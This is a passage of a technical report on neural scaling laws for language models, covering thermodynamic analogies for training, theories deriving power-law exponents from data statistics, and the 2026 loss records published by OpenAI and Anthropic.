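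Some physicists have applied equilibrium ideas to training itself. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues at MIT, 2025) precisely defines temperature, heat capacity and entropy for a model in training.

Liu and colleagues start with stochastic gradient descent, the basic method behind most training. At each step the optimiser uses a small batch of examples to estimate which change in the parameters would lower the loss, then makes a small change in that direction. The learning rate sets the size of the change. Because each batch is only a sample, the estimates are noisy, and at a constant learning rate the parameters keep jittering instead of settling completely. They treat this jitter as thermal motion.

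They picture the loss as a landscape with a river at the bottom of a steep valley. Training drifts slowly along the river, which lowers the loss, while it bounces quickly between the valley's sides. The simplest version has one coordinate x across the valley and one coordinate y along the river:

loss = c(y) + ½·a(y)·x²

Here c is the height of the riverbed and a is the sharpness of the valley. The analysis treats y as fixed, since it changes slowly, and works out how far x strays from the bottom. A step multiplies x by (1 − ηa), where η is the learning rate, and adds noise of size ησ, where σ measures the noise in the gradient estimate. Once the jitter is steady, its variance V stays the same from one step to the next:

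V = (1 − ηa)²·V + η²σ²

For a small learning rate this gives V ≈ ησ²/(2a). The average extra loss from the jitter is ½aV, or ησ²/4.

The sharpness has cancelled out, so steep and gentle valleys add the same amount of loss. Physicists call this kind of result equipartition. A vibrating atom, for example, has the same average energy whether its spring is stiff or loose. The extra loss, which Liu and colleagues call thermal loss, is proportional to the learning rate, and the other quantities follow from that.

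| Thermodynamic quantity | Meaning in training |
|---|---|
| Temperature | The learning rate |
| Heat capacity | The rise in thermal loss per unit of learning rate |
| Entropy | A measure of the valley's width, about −½ times the log of its sharpness, up to constants |

Entropy also produces a force. The jitter tends to push training toward wider valleys because they have higher entropy, sometimes against the downward slope of the valley floor.

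Liu and colleagues tested the theory on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They trained it for 10,000 steps with different final learning rates η. When η was fairly high, the final loss fit the line 3.145 + 110η. By that fit, a final rate of 0.0005 adds 0.055 to the loss. From the slope, they estimated that about 5 million directions, or 4% of the total, are steep enough to count as valley directions.

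The linear fit fails when the final learning rate is very low. Loss was lowest at a final rate of about 0.00005 and rose below that, because the rate had dropped too quickly for the jitter to stay in equilibrium. A separate test for the entropic force compared runs with different learning rates. The runs lined up reasonably well, so the force was small, at least early in training.

Liu and colleagues simplify heavily in their theory. To find the best way to lower the learning rate, they assume that the landscape has one dimension or that every valley is equally sharp. They treat the river as straight, although it probably bends, and ignore momentum and weight decay, two standard parts of training. Their experiments cover only the early training of one small model.

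A second group obtained the gas law itself. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics...*, study networks whose output stays the same when every parameter is multiplied by the same number, a simplified version of a common design. In such a network the gradient is always at right angles to the list of parameters, viewed as one long vector. Every noisy step therefore makes the vector slightly longer. Weight decay, which shrinks all parameters a little at each step, makes it shorter. The two effects balance when

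λr² = (d − 1)·T

where λ is the strength of the weight decay, r the length of the vector, d the number of parameters, and T half the effective learning rate (the learning rate divided by r²) times the noise variance. Halving both sides gives pV = RT, with λ as the pressure, r²/2 as the volume and (d − 1)/2 as the gas constant R. At a fixed temperature, doubling the weight decay halves the "volume", just as doubling the pressure on a gas does.

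The match is exact only if the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in every direction, and if training steps are small enough to treat as continuous. Under those assumptions, the result resembles the gas law more closely than any scaling law does. It holds even though the parameters interact strongly, unlike the molecules of an ideal gas.

Neither result is about scaling curves. The gas law that Sadrtdinov and colleagues derived predicts the length of the parameter vector and does not include the loss. The thermal loss is only the part of the loss that comes from jitter. A scaling law describes how far the rest of the loss, the riverbed, falls as models and datasets grow, and Liu and colleagues do not specify the riverbed's shape.

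Two models with the same size, data and compute can end with different losses because one finished at a higher learning rate. The recipe therefore has to fix the learning rate too, and a prediction that leaves it out will be wrong by a small but measurable amount.

### Is smooth scaling only a baseline?

This report takes much of its definition of emergence from Krakauer and colleagues, but they treat a smooth scaling law as the baseline. Their evidence of emergence is "the breaking of scaling", when small and large systems scale with different exponents. A change of exponent suggests that the system has reorganised internally.

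Under a power law, every tenfold increase in compute removes the same share of the remaining gap to the irreducible loss, whatever the model's size. Nothing in the curve therefore suggests that large models differ in kind from small ones.

Krakauer and colleagues are also strict about which breaks count as emergence. In "double descent", the test loss falls as a model grows, rises as the model overfits, and then falls again. Other researchers have proposed this as a case of emergence, but they reject it because simple linear regression can also produce it. They find work in preparation by Guth and Ménard more persuasive. In that work, the peak of the double descent in an image-recognition network coincided with a change in the statistical pattern of the parameters.

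A defender of the argument can reply that the gas law has no breaks either. If we add more gas at the same density and temperature, nothing reorganises, yet pressure is still a standard example of a coarse-grained variable. Krakauer and colleagues say that emergence does not require discontinuity. The gas law counts as emergent because of how it relates the molecules to the pressure, which are two levels of the same system. A break in scaling is evidence about whether large systems have an organisation that small ones lack, which is a separate question.

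This reply is enough to defend the claim that scaling laws are effective laws, at least to within a few percent and for a fixed recipe. It does not show that they are emergent by the standard of Krakauer and colleagues, who regard an effective law as only a minimum sign of emergence. Scaling laws do count as emergent under Carroll and Parola's broader definition, most clearly in the case of the training curves. The reply also does not support the popular idea that models gain emergent properties just by moving further along a smooth curve.

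### Does it matter that training aims at the loss?

Another objection, from Krakauer and colleagues, is that all engineered systems hide irrelevant details from their users, yet we rarely call them emergent, because someone designed or trained them to behave that way. If training "programs" a global property into a model, they write, we would hardly call the behaviour emergent. They make this point about language models' abilities, but it applies even more directly to the loss, which pretraining minimises. By contrast, nobody adjusts the molecules of a gas to produce a chosen pressure.

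Training is designed to lower the loss, not to produce a power law. Each run optimises one model without comparing it to smaller ones, and nothing in the procedure sets the exponent to 0.076. Hestness and colleagues found that even changing the optimiser barely changed the slope. Engineers likewise built steam engines to do work, and still had to discover the laws of thermodynamics that governed them. Simon and colleagues use this history to argue that technology often comes before theory.

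Holtzman and colleagues make a related point, that the choice of training objective does not determine everything a model will do. Several architectures designed to use long passages of context often fail to use them. BERT, an earlier language model, turned out to work as a store of facts without any training for that purpose.

The answer works for the shape of the curve but not for the fact that the loss falls. Lower loss from more resources is roughly what developers pay for, so the fall is no evidence of emergence.

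The smoothness of scaling curves also comes partly from the care researchers take in obtaining them. Hestness and colleagues retuned models that drifted above the line, and the compute law of Kaplan and colleagues assumes the best possible division of the compute budget. A scaling law is therefore partly a record of what careful developers can achieve. This does not make it an artefact, since a physicist who gets a bad reading also checks the apparatus for leaks. But it is a reason to expect untuned runs to lie above the curve, and to find the smoothness less impressive than that of a gas law.

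### What would have to change inside the network?

The remaining disagreement is whether evidence must come from inside the network, as Krakauer and colleagues require for language models. Besides the transformer trained on Othello moves, they cite a network in which a non-linear drop in test loss coincided with a new internal representation of syntax. The representation also seemed to allow a simpler description of what the network was doing.

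They also question the horizontal axis of these graphs. The temperature that controls a physical phase transition is a single quantity, whereas "scale" stands for billions of interdependent parameters, a huge body of human-written text, or both. The doubt is fair but not decisive, because temperature also summarises an enormous number of molecular speeds. A summary only has to be sufficient for the prediction. A token count is sufficient only while the mix of text stays the same, since a model would learn far less from a billion tokens of repeated boilerplate than from a billion varied ones. The argument therefore requires a fixed recipe.

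The narrow claim about scaling laws doesn't seem to require evidence from inside the network. Boyle could establish how pressure and volume are related without knowing that molecules exist. There is more reason to demand such evidence when someone infers from the curves that a model whose loss keeps falling must be forming compact general concepts. Language models learn their structure from text, and some of the regularity may belong to the text. Simon and colleagues themselves suggest that if trained networks mostly reflect the structure of their data, studying them may amount to studying the data.

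Krakauer and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a model matches the details of its training environment one by one, with no coarse-grained internal model. Larger models would match more of these details, and their loss could fall smoothly as they did. Loss could also fall smoothly for a model that was gradually discovering general rules, so the loss curve alone can't distinguish the two.

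## Where do the power laws come from?

Kinetic theory derives the gas law, including its exponents, from the motion of molecules. A comparable theory of scaling laws would derive a power law with the right exponent from facts about text and training. Researchers have proposed at least half a dozen derivations. Most trace the power law to regularities in the training data, and a few trace it to the network or how it learns.

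### Sampling noise and fine detail

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, distinguish two ways that more data or a larger model can help. In the variance-limited regime, the remaining error comes from random sampling. The average loss on a random training set of D examples differs from the average over all possible examples, and the variance of that difference shrinks as 1/D. If training responds smoothly to this noise, the test loss it causes also shrinks as 1/D, so the exponent is 1 for any architecture and dataset. For very wide networks, by a similar argument, the excess loss shrinks as 1 over the width, which grows roughly as the square root of the number of parameters.

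Language models improve far more slowly than this, so sampling noise can't be what limits them. In the resolution-limited regime, the error comes from detail that the model can't yet resolve. Suppose that the data lie on a surface with d dimensions inside a much larger space, as photographs with millions of pixels may vary in only a few dozen independent ways. Mathematicians call such a surface a manifold. The model learns the right answer at each training point and interpolates between them. The distance from a new point to its nearest training point shrinks as D^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as much data. If the model fits the target in straight pieces, the loss typically falls as the fourth power of that distance, which gives

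L ∝ D^(−4/d)

With d = 8 the exponent is 0.5, and with d = 40 it is 0.1. In the second case, halving the distance takes about a trillion times as much data and cuts the loss by a factor of 16.

Bahri and colleagues tested this on networks trained to imitate another network, where they could choose d, and the exponents followed 4/d. On standard image datasets the relationship was less clear, though the exponent still depended on the inputs, as the theory requires. It changed when they switched datasets or added noise to the images, but not when they merged the categories the network had to recognise. The argument is harder to apply to language because, as Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) point out in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, sequences of discrete tokens have no obvious manifold.

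Another version of the argument doesn't need the manifold. Very wide networks can behave like linear regression on a fixed set of features, which can be solved exactly. The spectrum of the features lists the variance along each independent direction, from largest to smallest. If the variance of the i-th direction falls as i^(−(1+α)), the loss falls as N^(−α), where N is the amount of data or the number of parameters, whichever is scarce.

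In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) derive scaling laws for data and parameters together. They generate data with a chosen spectrum, pass it through random non-linear features, fit a regression to the result and average over the random choices. The solution has the same shape as the curves Kaplan and colleagues measured, including the plateau when data or parameters run short.

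The scaling law requires a power-law spectrum in the data, because data that vary equally in every direction produce no scaling law. It also requires non-linear features, which extend the raw data's power law to many more directions. Maloney and colleagues describe the result as a "lack of universality", since the exponent depends on how the data are structured. The features in their model stay fixed during training, though, whereas language models learn theirs. The model also assumes unlimited compute, so it can't give a scaling law for compute.

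### Skills in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, replace directions of variation with skills. They suppose that predicting text breaks down into many separate pieces of knowledge or ability, called quanta, such as recalling a fact or closing a bracket. Their derivation assumes that a model either has a given quantum or lacks it, that models learn the most useful quanta first, and that the frequencies with which quanta are needed to predict text follow a power law.

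We rank the quanta by use and assume the k-th one matters for a share p_k of tokens, with p_k proportional to k^(−(α+1)). A model that has learned the first n quanta still does badly on every token that needs a later one. The shares of those later quanta have a sum proportional to n^(−α), so the loss above the floor falls as a power of n. We still need to find how n grows with each resource.

- If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the number of parameters N, and the loss above the floor falls as N^(−α).
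- If a model needs at least τ examples to learn a quantum, the last one it learns satisfies D·p_n = τ. Then n grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the loss above the floor falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

To illustrate the second result, let α = 1, so that p_k = 0.608/k². The most common quantum matters for 61% of tokens, the next for 15% and the third for 7%. Suppose a missing quantum adds 1 to the loss on each token where it matters, and learning a quantum takes 100 examples.

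| Training examples | Rarest share with 100 examples | Quanta learned | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 7 | 0.081 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 24 | 0.025 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 77 | 0.0078 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.00001 | 246 | 0.0025 |

Each tenfold increase in data cuts the remaining loss to a little under a third of its previous value. This is a power law with an exponent of 1/2, as the formula predicts. With unlimited data, a tenfold increase in parameters would cut the remaining loss to about a tenth.

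Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task that satisfies the assumptions. Each input contains 100 random bits and a marker that selects one of 500 subtasks. For each subtask, the network must say whether the sum of three particular bits is odd or even, and the subtasks appear with power-law frequencies. As they increased the data, the network learned individual subtasks abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly as a power law. (What such jumps imply for a language model's abilities is a separate question.)

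The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens for Pythia, a family of openly published models of increasing size. If each token depended on one quantum, its loss should drop once as models grow and then stay low. Some tokens behaved this way, but the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes. They suggest that most tokens depend on many quanta, which is plausible but makes their theory harder to refute. They also grouped tokens into candidate skills automatically, and tentatively found that the frequencies of these skills roughly followed a power law matching Pythia's scaling exponent of 0.083.

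That exponent is doubtful. Michaud and colleagues fitted Pythia's losses without an irreducible loss, although their theory includes one. When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the same losses with an irreducible loss, the exponent nearly doubled and the fitting error fell almost tenfold. A match with 0.083 is therefore not strong evidence for the theory.

The model also makes a prediction that can be tested without identifying the quanta. If the parameter exponent is α, the data exponent must be α/(α+1), which is always smaller. Hoffmann and colleagues found a parameter exponent of 0.34, which implies a data exponent of 0.25, close to the 0.28 they found. Kaplan and colleagues instead found a larger exponent for data (0.095) than for parameters (0.076).

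Changing the learning order changes the exponents. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) considers a "Domino" model, in which a network learns skills strictly one after another and each takes the same time. The loss then falls as the number of training steps to the power −α, rather than −α/(α+1) as in the quantization model. In both models, if the frequency of the kth most common skill falls as 1/k, roughly as word frequencies do, α is zero and the predicted power law disappears, so quanta can't simply be words.

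*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends this idea to link model size and data in one formula, on the grounds that both limit the same hidden number of learned skills. Repeating the same text does not help a model find skills that the text lacks. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) applies the idea to programs that learn board games by playing against themselves. In Connect Four and Pentago, the frequency of board positions also follows a power law in their rank, so the explanation need not be limited to language.

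### Looking further back in the text

All these theories depend on a quantity that is hard to measure in real text, such as the dimension of a manifold or the frequency of a skill. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) instead use two measurable quantities. They propose that more data mainly helps a model use tokens further back in the context.

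The first quantity, γ, describes how much earlier text helps. Let H_n be the average uncertainty about the next token for an ideal predictor that sees the previous n tokens. Seeing more text can only reduce it, and it approaches a floor H_∞ as

H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

The other quantity, β, describes how fast the link between two tokens weakens with distance. A table can list, for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, the difference between how often they occur n places apart and how often they would do so by chance. The strongest pattern in this table shrinks as n^(−β).

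The scaling law follows in four steps.

1. In a sample of D tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of size about 1/√D.
2. A real correlation at distance n stands out from this noise only if n^(−β) is larger than 1/√D, which requires D to exceed about n^(2β).
3. The greatest distance at which a model can learn to use a token therefore grows as D^(1/(2β)).
4. If the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance, its loss is close to H_n at that distance, and the gap to the floor is D^(1/(2β)) raised to the power −γ.

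The data exponent is therefore

α_D = γ/(2β)

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured β by counting pairs of tokens. They couldn't measure γ by counting, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length, so they trained models on as much text as they could and estimated H_n from the loss at each context length. Several architectures gave consistent values, so γ seems to be a property of the text rather than the network. They then compared the prediction with transformers trained on increasing amounts of each text.

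| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| β | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted α_D | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| α_D fitted to the first eight data sizes (95% interval) | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

On TinyStories, for example, training on ten times as much data lets a model use context from about 3.7 times as far back, which shrinks the gap between its loss and the lowest achievable loss to about 65% of its previous size.

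The same two numbers, γ and β, also allow a stricter test. Each context length has its own curve of loss against the amount of data, and all the curves should coincide after rescaling with γ and β. In most cases they nearly did. The exception was a Llama-style model on TinyStories, whose curves lined up best with β at about 0.65, well below the measured 0.88, although its overall loss still fit the predicted exponent.

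This is the best evidence so far that a language model's scaling exponent can be derived without fitting it to a scaling curve, but it comes from a small range. Even with the most data, the models could use only a few tens of tokens of context, whereas current commercial models accept more than 100,000 tokens and train on trillions. The fitted exponent for TinyStories also drifts down, to between 0.149 and 0.175, when the fit includes larger datasets. Cagnetta and colleagues expect such a drift as the usable distance approaches the longest context a model can accept. The fourth step is also an assumption, which held in their experiments but which they expect to fail for shallow networks and for regression on fixed features.

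### From word counts to a learning curve

In *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, Dębowski (2025) derives neural scaling from the much older Zipf's law through a chain of theorems, each with its own assumptions.

| Step | What it says |
|---|---|
| Zipf's law | The frequency of the k-th most common word falls as a power of k |
| Heaps' law | The number of distinct words in the first t words of a text grows as t^b, with b below 1 |
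| Hilberg's hypothesis | The total uncertainty in a text of t words is a steady amount per word plus an extra part that grows as t^b |
| Neural scaling | The loss above the floor, after training on t words, falls no faster than t^(−(1−b)) |

The Santa Fe process, an artificial source, shows why the steps connect. Each token names a numbered fact and states whether it is true. Coin tosses settle the truth of every fact in advance, and the source picks which fact to mention according to Zipf's law. A reader can't predict whether a fact is true the first time it comes up, but can predict it perfectly every time after that. The number of distinct facts mentioned in the first t tokens grows as t^b, so the rate of new facts and the avoidable part of the reader's loss both fall as t^(b−1). Dębowski notes that the quantization model describes this same process, and the two give the same data exponent.

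For more realistic text, the last theorem gives only upper limits on the exponents, 1 − b for data and (1 − b)/b for parameters. Studies that estimate uncertainty by compressing text put b at about 0.8 in many languages, so the limits are about 0.20 and 0.25. The exponents of Kaplan and colleagues are below these limits, but those of Hoffmann and colleagues, 0.28 for data and 0.34 for parameters, are above them. Either 0.8 is too high for the text that Hoffmann and colleagues used, or their fitted exponents are misleading, or one of the theorem's assumptions fails. Dębowski describes the assumption about compute as fragile and warns that a parameter count is an imperfect measure of how much information a network holds.

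The γ in Cagnetta and colleagues' result corresponds to 1 − b in Hilberg's hypothesis, so Dębowski's cap on the data exponent is γ itself, or 0.325 for TinyStories. The transformers reached only 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues say the shortfall arises because a model needs about n^1.8 tokens of data to detect a correlation at distance n.

### Power laws from data that have none

Most of these derivations obtain a power law by starting from one. The spectrum, the frequency of skills, the correlations between tokens and the word counts all follow power laws, either by assumption or by measurement. Barkeshli and colleagues asked what happens when the data contain no power laws.

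One study trained small transformers to predict the next point in random walks on a network, treating each point as a token. The network had 8,192 points and about 53,000 links, placed at random so that every pair of points had the same chance of being linked. Each step of a walk moves to a randomly chosen neighbour of the current point, and a point has 13 neighbours on average. Correlations along a walk decay exponentially, and neither the number of links per point nor the spectrum of the network follows a power law.

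The loss still fell as a power law, with a mean exponent of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. The power law's squared error was about a seventh of the best exponential curve's for parameters and about a twenty-fourth for data. The transformers improved more slowly with data than a program that simply tallied how often each step occurred. The excess loss of such a program would shrink as 1/D, as in the variance-limited regime.

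Barkeshli and colleagues then moved from random walks toward real language in stages, training two-layer transformers at each stage. In one stage, each token depended only on the token before it, with probabilities taken from web text. In others, they trained on text that a one-layer or two-layer transformer had generated.

| Training data | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 1.03 | 0.75 |
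| Web text reduced to pairs of neighbouring tokens | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The structure of the data therefore strongly affects the exponents, even though the power law doesn't require it. Adding power laws to the random networks improved the fit in one case and made it slightly worse in another.

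The exponents depend on the training method as well as the data. On web text, Barkeshli and colleagues found a parameter exponent of about 0.35 with the standard rules for setting initial values and learning rates, and 0.50 with newer rules that adjust both to the network's width. They suggest that a perfect choice of training method at every size might remove the power law in parameters, since small networks often fail because they are hard to train rather than too small to represent the answer.

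*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* describes one way a power law can arise from the training process itself. A language model often has to be nearly certain about the next token, which requires very large raw scores as input to the softmax function. Let s be the typical size of those scores, which training has to build up. Once s is large, but still far below its target, the loss is proportional to 1/s and the gradient that increases s is proportional to 1/s². The scores therefore grow as the cube root of training time, and the loss falls as time to the power −1/3. The derivation assumes that the right answers are close to certain, but it doesn't assume a power law in the data. The Pythia models' behavior during training was consistent with this result.

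### Universality or too many explanations?

The same kind of curve can thus arise from sampling noise, the geometry of the inputs, the frequency of skills, correlations in text, or the arithmetic of softmax. One could call this universality, the term physicists use when systems that differ in detail obey the same large-scale law.

Physicists usually reserve "universality" for cases where very different systems share the same exponent, as materials do near a phase transition, and a theory explains why the details don't affect it. The variance-limited regime meets this standard, and the one-third law would if it proves as general as its derivation suggests. Elsewhere, scaling curves share only their form. Their exponents change with the text and the training rules, and even with the size of a random network. Reducing the network from 8,192 points to 1,000 lowered the parameter exponent from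 1.03 to 0.67.

Cagnetta and colleagues propose a narrower kind of universality, in which many deep architectures share one exponent on any given text and differ only in the height of the curve. The word models of Hestness and colleagues fit this pattern. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, asks why data should contain power laws. He treats a dataset as a grid and joins neighbouring inputs at random, where a join means that the same rule handles both. Near a critical density of joins, the sizes of the connected clusters follow a power law, and each cluster acts as one of the quanta of Michaud and colleagues. Well above that density, one giant cluster dominates, which corresponds to the manifold of Bahri and colleagues. The model combines two rival accounts, but its predicted data exponent of 1/2 is well above the values that Hoffmann and colleagues and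 Kaplan and colleagues fitted to language models. Brill also leaves open how to convert his measure of model size into a parameter count.

Another explanation is that the fitted formula is flexible. A power law with a floor has three adjustable constants, and over a limited range it can imitate many curves that flatten slowly. In the quantization model, some assumptions yield only an approximate power law with a small logarithmic correction, which a fit could easily miss. Barkeshli and colleagues showed that exponential curves fit much worse, but they did not rule out every alternative. They also found that the fitted exponents depended on the range of sizes included, even in Hoffmann and colleagues' data. When they fitted those data separately for each model size, the data exponent varied from about 0.3 to 0.6.

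Both explanations seem partly right, and they matter for different claims. Forecasting the loss does not require knowing which mechanism is at work. If several mechanisms produce the same form, that form is more likely to recur with new data, although the exponent may change. This supports treating scaling laws as effective laws.

The transformers trained on random walks had little to learn beyond a table of about 107,000 possible steps and their probabilities, yet their loss followed a power law. A power law in a language model's loss is therefore not evidence that the model has collected discrete skills or learned general concepts.

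### Which exponents can researchers predict?

| Exponent | Can researchers predict it? |
|---|---|
| Data, when sampling noise limits a model of fixed size | Yes: it is 1, but large language models operate under other limits |
| Data, for deep networks that have ample parameters and compute | Yes, from γ and β, on two texts and with a few tens of tokens of usable context |
| Training time, while a model is learning to be nearly certain | Yes, provisionally: 1/3, with support from one family of language models |
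| Parameters, for language models | No: the quantization model relates it to the data exponent, but fitted values disagree about the relation |
| Compute, when developers divide it in the best way between parameters and data | No: it depends on the parameter exponent |

Simon and colleagues' negative conclusion about predicting exponents therefore still holds for full-sized models. Developers most need the exponent for compute, because compute is what they buy, but Dębowski writes that nobody seems to have derived a law for it. None of these theories predicts the height of the curve for a real language model either, so even with a perfect theory of the exponents, developers would still have to train a series of small models to measure it.

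## When do scaling laws stop holding?

A scaling law relates loss to scale for one recipe, much as Boyle's law relates a gas's pressure to its volume at a fixed temperature. If the gas warms up, its pressure departs from the curve, but this doesn't refute Boyle's law. A forecast based on a scaling law can fail because the curve bends at scales nobody has tried, or because developers have changed the recipe. The difference became important in November 2026, when OpenAI published losses that had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before.

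### A law about scale and a trend over time

*Scaling Laws*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes teams that risk a year of computing time on extrapolations from small training runs. They keep the training recipe fixed, so they can use the curve to predict what the same recipe would achieve at a larger scale.

A chart of one company's models by release date mixes several changes. Between two releases, the company may have used more compute, cleaned up its training text and redesigned the network. One formula covers both cases:

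L(t) = E + A(t)·C(t)^(−α)

Here C(t) is the compute the developer uses at time t, and A(t) depends on the recipe at that time. A better recipe lowers A, which reduces the loss, as extra compute does. With α = 0.15, halving A reduces the loss as much as a roughly hundredfold increase in compute. We can combine the two into effective compute, the amount that would have produced the same loss under the old recipe.

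Suppose effective compute grows fivefold every year. The gap between the loss and E then shrinks by 21% each year. If the gap starts at 0.40, the loss falls by 0.086 in the first year, 0.067 in the second and 0.053 in the third. The loss curve therefore flattens over time even though effective compute grows exponentially. For the loss to fall faster than this, effective compute has to grow more than fivefold a year, or the constants E and α have to change.

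The constants in a scaling law can change because they also depend on the training recipe. Barkeshli and colleagues found that even the exponent depends on the training text and on the rules for setting the learning rate.

### Why the 2020 advice was wrong

The best-known correction to a scaling law came from a difference in training recipe. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a smaller share of any extra compute should go into model size than Kaplan and colleagues had estimated in 2020.

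Part of the disagreement comes from the learning rate, which developers lower gradually during a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule and number of steps for all their models. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run, because they found that a much longer schedule produces a worse model.

A run that stops while the learning rate is still high keeps the thermal loss that Liu and colleagues described. Short runs then have a higher loss than they could reach, so the loss seems to fall faster with more data than it really does.

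An exaggerated data exponent leads to oversized models. Take a formula of the 2022 kind,

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

and fix the product of N and D, which sets the compute. At the best split, a·A/N^a equals b·B/D^b, so the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power b/(a + b). With the 2022 values, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, the power is 0.45. Ten times the compute then calls for 2.8 times the parameters and 3.5 times the data. If badly timed schedules made b look like 0.6, the same calculation would call for 4.3 times the parameters and only 2.3 times the data. (The value 0.6 is invented for illustration.)

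The 2020 curves may have described the models they were fitted to well, but it was a mistake to treat them as a guide to the best possible training, because a different schedule would have given better results. The 2022 rule applies only when the goal is the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, write that developers now train frontier models on up to 100 times as much data as they would under that rule. The full formula in N and D might still describe such models.

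### A claimed slowdown at very large scale

A scaling law could also fail when the training recipe stays fixed. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (ICLR 2026) cites evidence that the cross-entropy loss of very large models falls more slowly than the power law predicts. It proposes that the total loss is the wrong quantity to fit, because only one part of it follows a power law.

The paper splits the loss into three parts, which it calls error-entropy, self-alignment and confidence, and examines 32 models whose sizes span five orders of magnitude. Only error-entropy followed a robust power law, while the other two parts stayed roughly constant as models grew. Error-entropy makes up most of the loss in small models but a smaller share in large ones, so the total loss resembles a power law at first and then flattens.

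Any law with an irreducible loss E flattens in the same way, with E in place of the nearly constant remainder. The finding is therefore evidence against a pure power law, such as the one Kaplan and colleagues fitted, but much weaker evidence against the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, which already includes an irreducible loss.

The decomposition may still change how to interpret the floor. If part of the floor comes from how models spread their probabilities rather than from the text itself, a different training recipe could lower it, and a value of E fitted to existing models would be too high.

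The published losses of frontier models do not show progress slowing each year, as a flattening curve should make it do.

### OpenAI's loss record

Pachocki released the losses of OpenAI's base models on the company's own code, though he acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German article about the release, lists the main values, and we can calculate the other two columns below from them.

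| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Current models in November 2026 | below 0.80 | below 2.2 | above 45% |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |

(The last column is a geometric mean, e^(−loss).) Even GPT-3.5's loss is far below 1.69, the floor that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated for different text and a different tokenizer. Code is full of predictable brackets and repeated names, which lower the loss.

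The loss of OpenAI's models fell unevenly. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, a model almost three years older. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training. The loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and it fell a lot between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

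Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to the loss by release date and estimated the break point from the data. They left out an unreleased internal OpenAI model. The break came in February 2026. Before it, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. In the nine months from February to November, the steeper line falls by about 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate.

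The factor of seven is uncertain because two slopes and the date of the break are estimated from 13 models. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on METR's work, METR gives a range of about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. Even a factor of four is a large acceleration.

### Anthropic's curve

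Anthropic published its own record on 4 December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, presented it as a response to OpenAI's release. The loss in Anthropic's record also falls over time, but the two companies used different test data, so the values on their charts can't be compared, and the shapes can be compared only roughly.

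Techkoll reports that METR added Anthropic's figures to its analysis and found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may come from the earlier years, when Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat, which makes OpenAI's later fall look like a sharper break.

### How large was the acceleration?

The formula for L(t) converts these slopes into growth in effective compute. The yearly growth factor is e raised to the power s/(α·(L − E)), where s is the yearly fall in the loss. It depends heavily on the floor E, which nobody knows for OpenAI's code. The table uses α = 0.15, a loss of 0.90 at the break, and four values of E. The value of α comes from other text, so the results are only illustrative.

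| Assumed floor E | Yearly growth before the break | Yearly growth after the break | Total growth needed to go from 0.91 to 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2× | 3.2× | 3× |
| 0.3 | 1.3× | 5.7× | 7× |
| 0.5 | 1.4× | 13× | 21× |
| 0.6 | 1.6× | 32× | 82× |

The acceleration required a modest amount of extra effective compute if the floor is far below current losses, but much more if the floor is close. According to KIberblick, Pachocki concedes this problem, because a small improvement in loss near an unknown floor could correspond to a large jump in ability.

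The last column covers the period from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the newer model of late 2026. These totals, spread over more than three and a half years, are less striking than the growth rates after the break. Much of the puzzle may be why so little of the improvement came before 2026.

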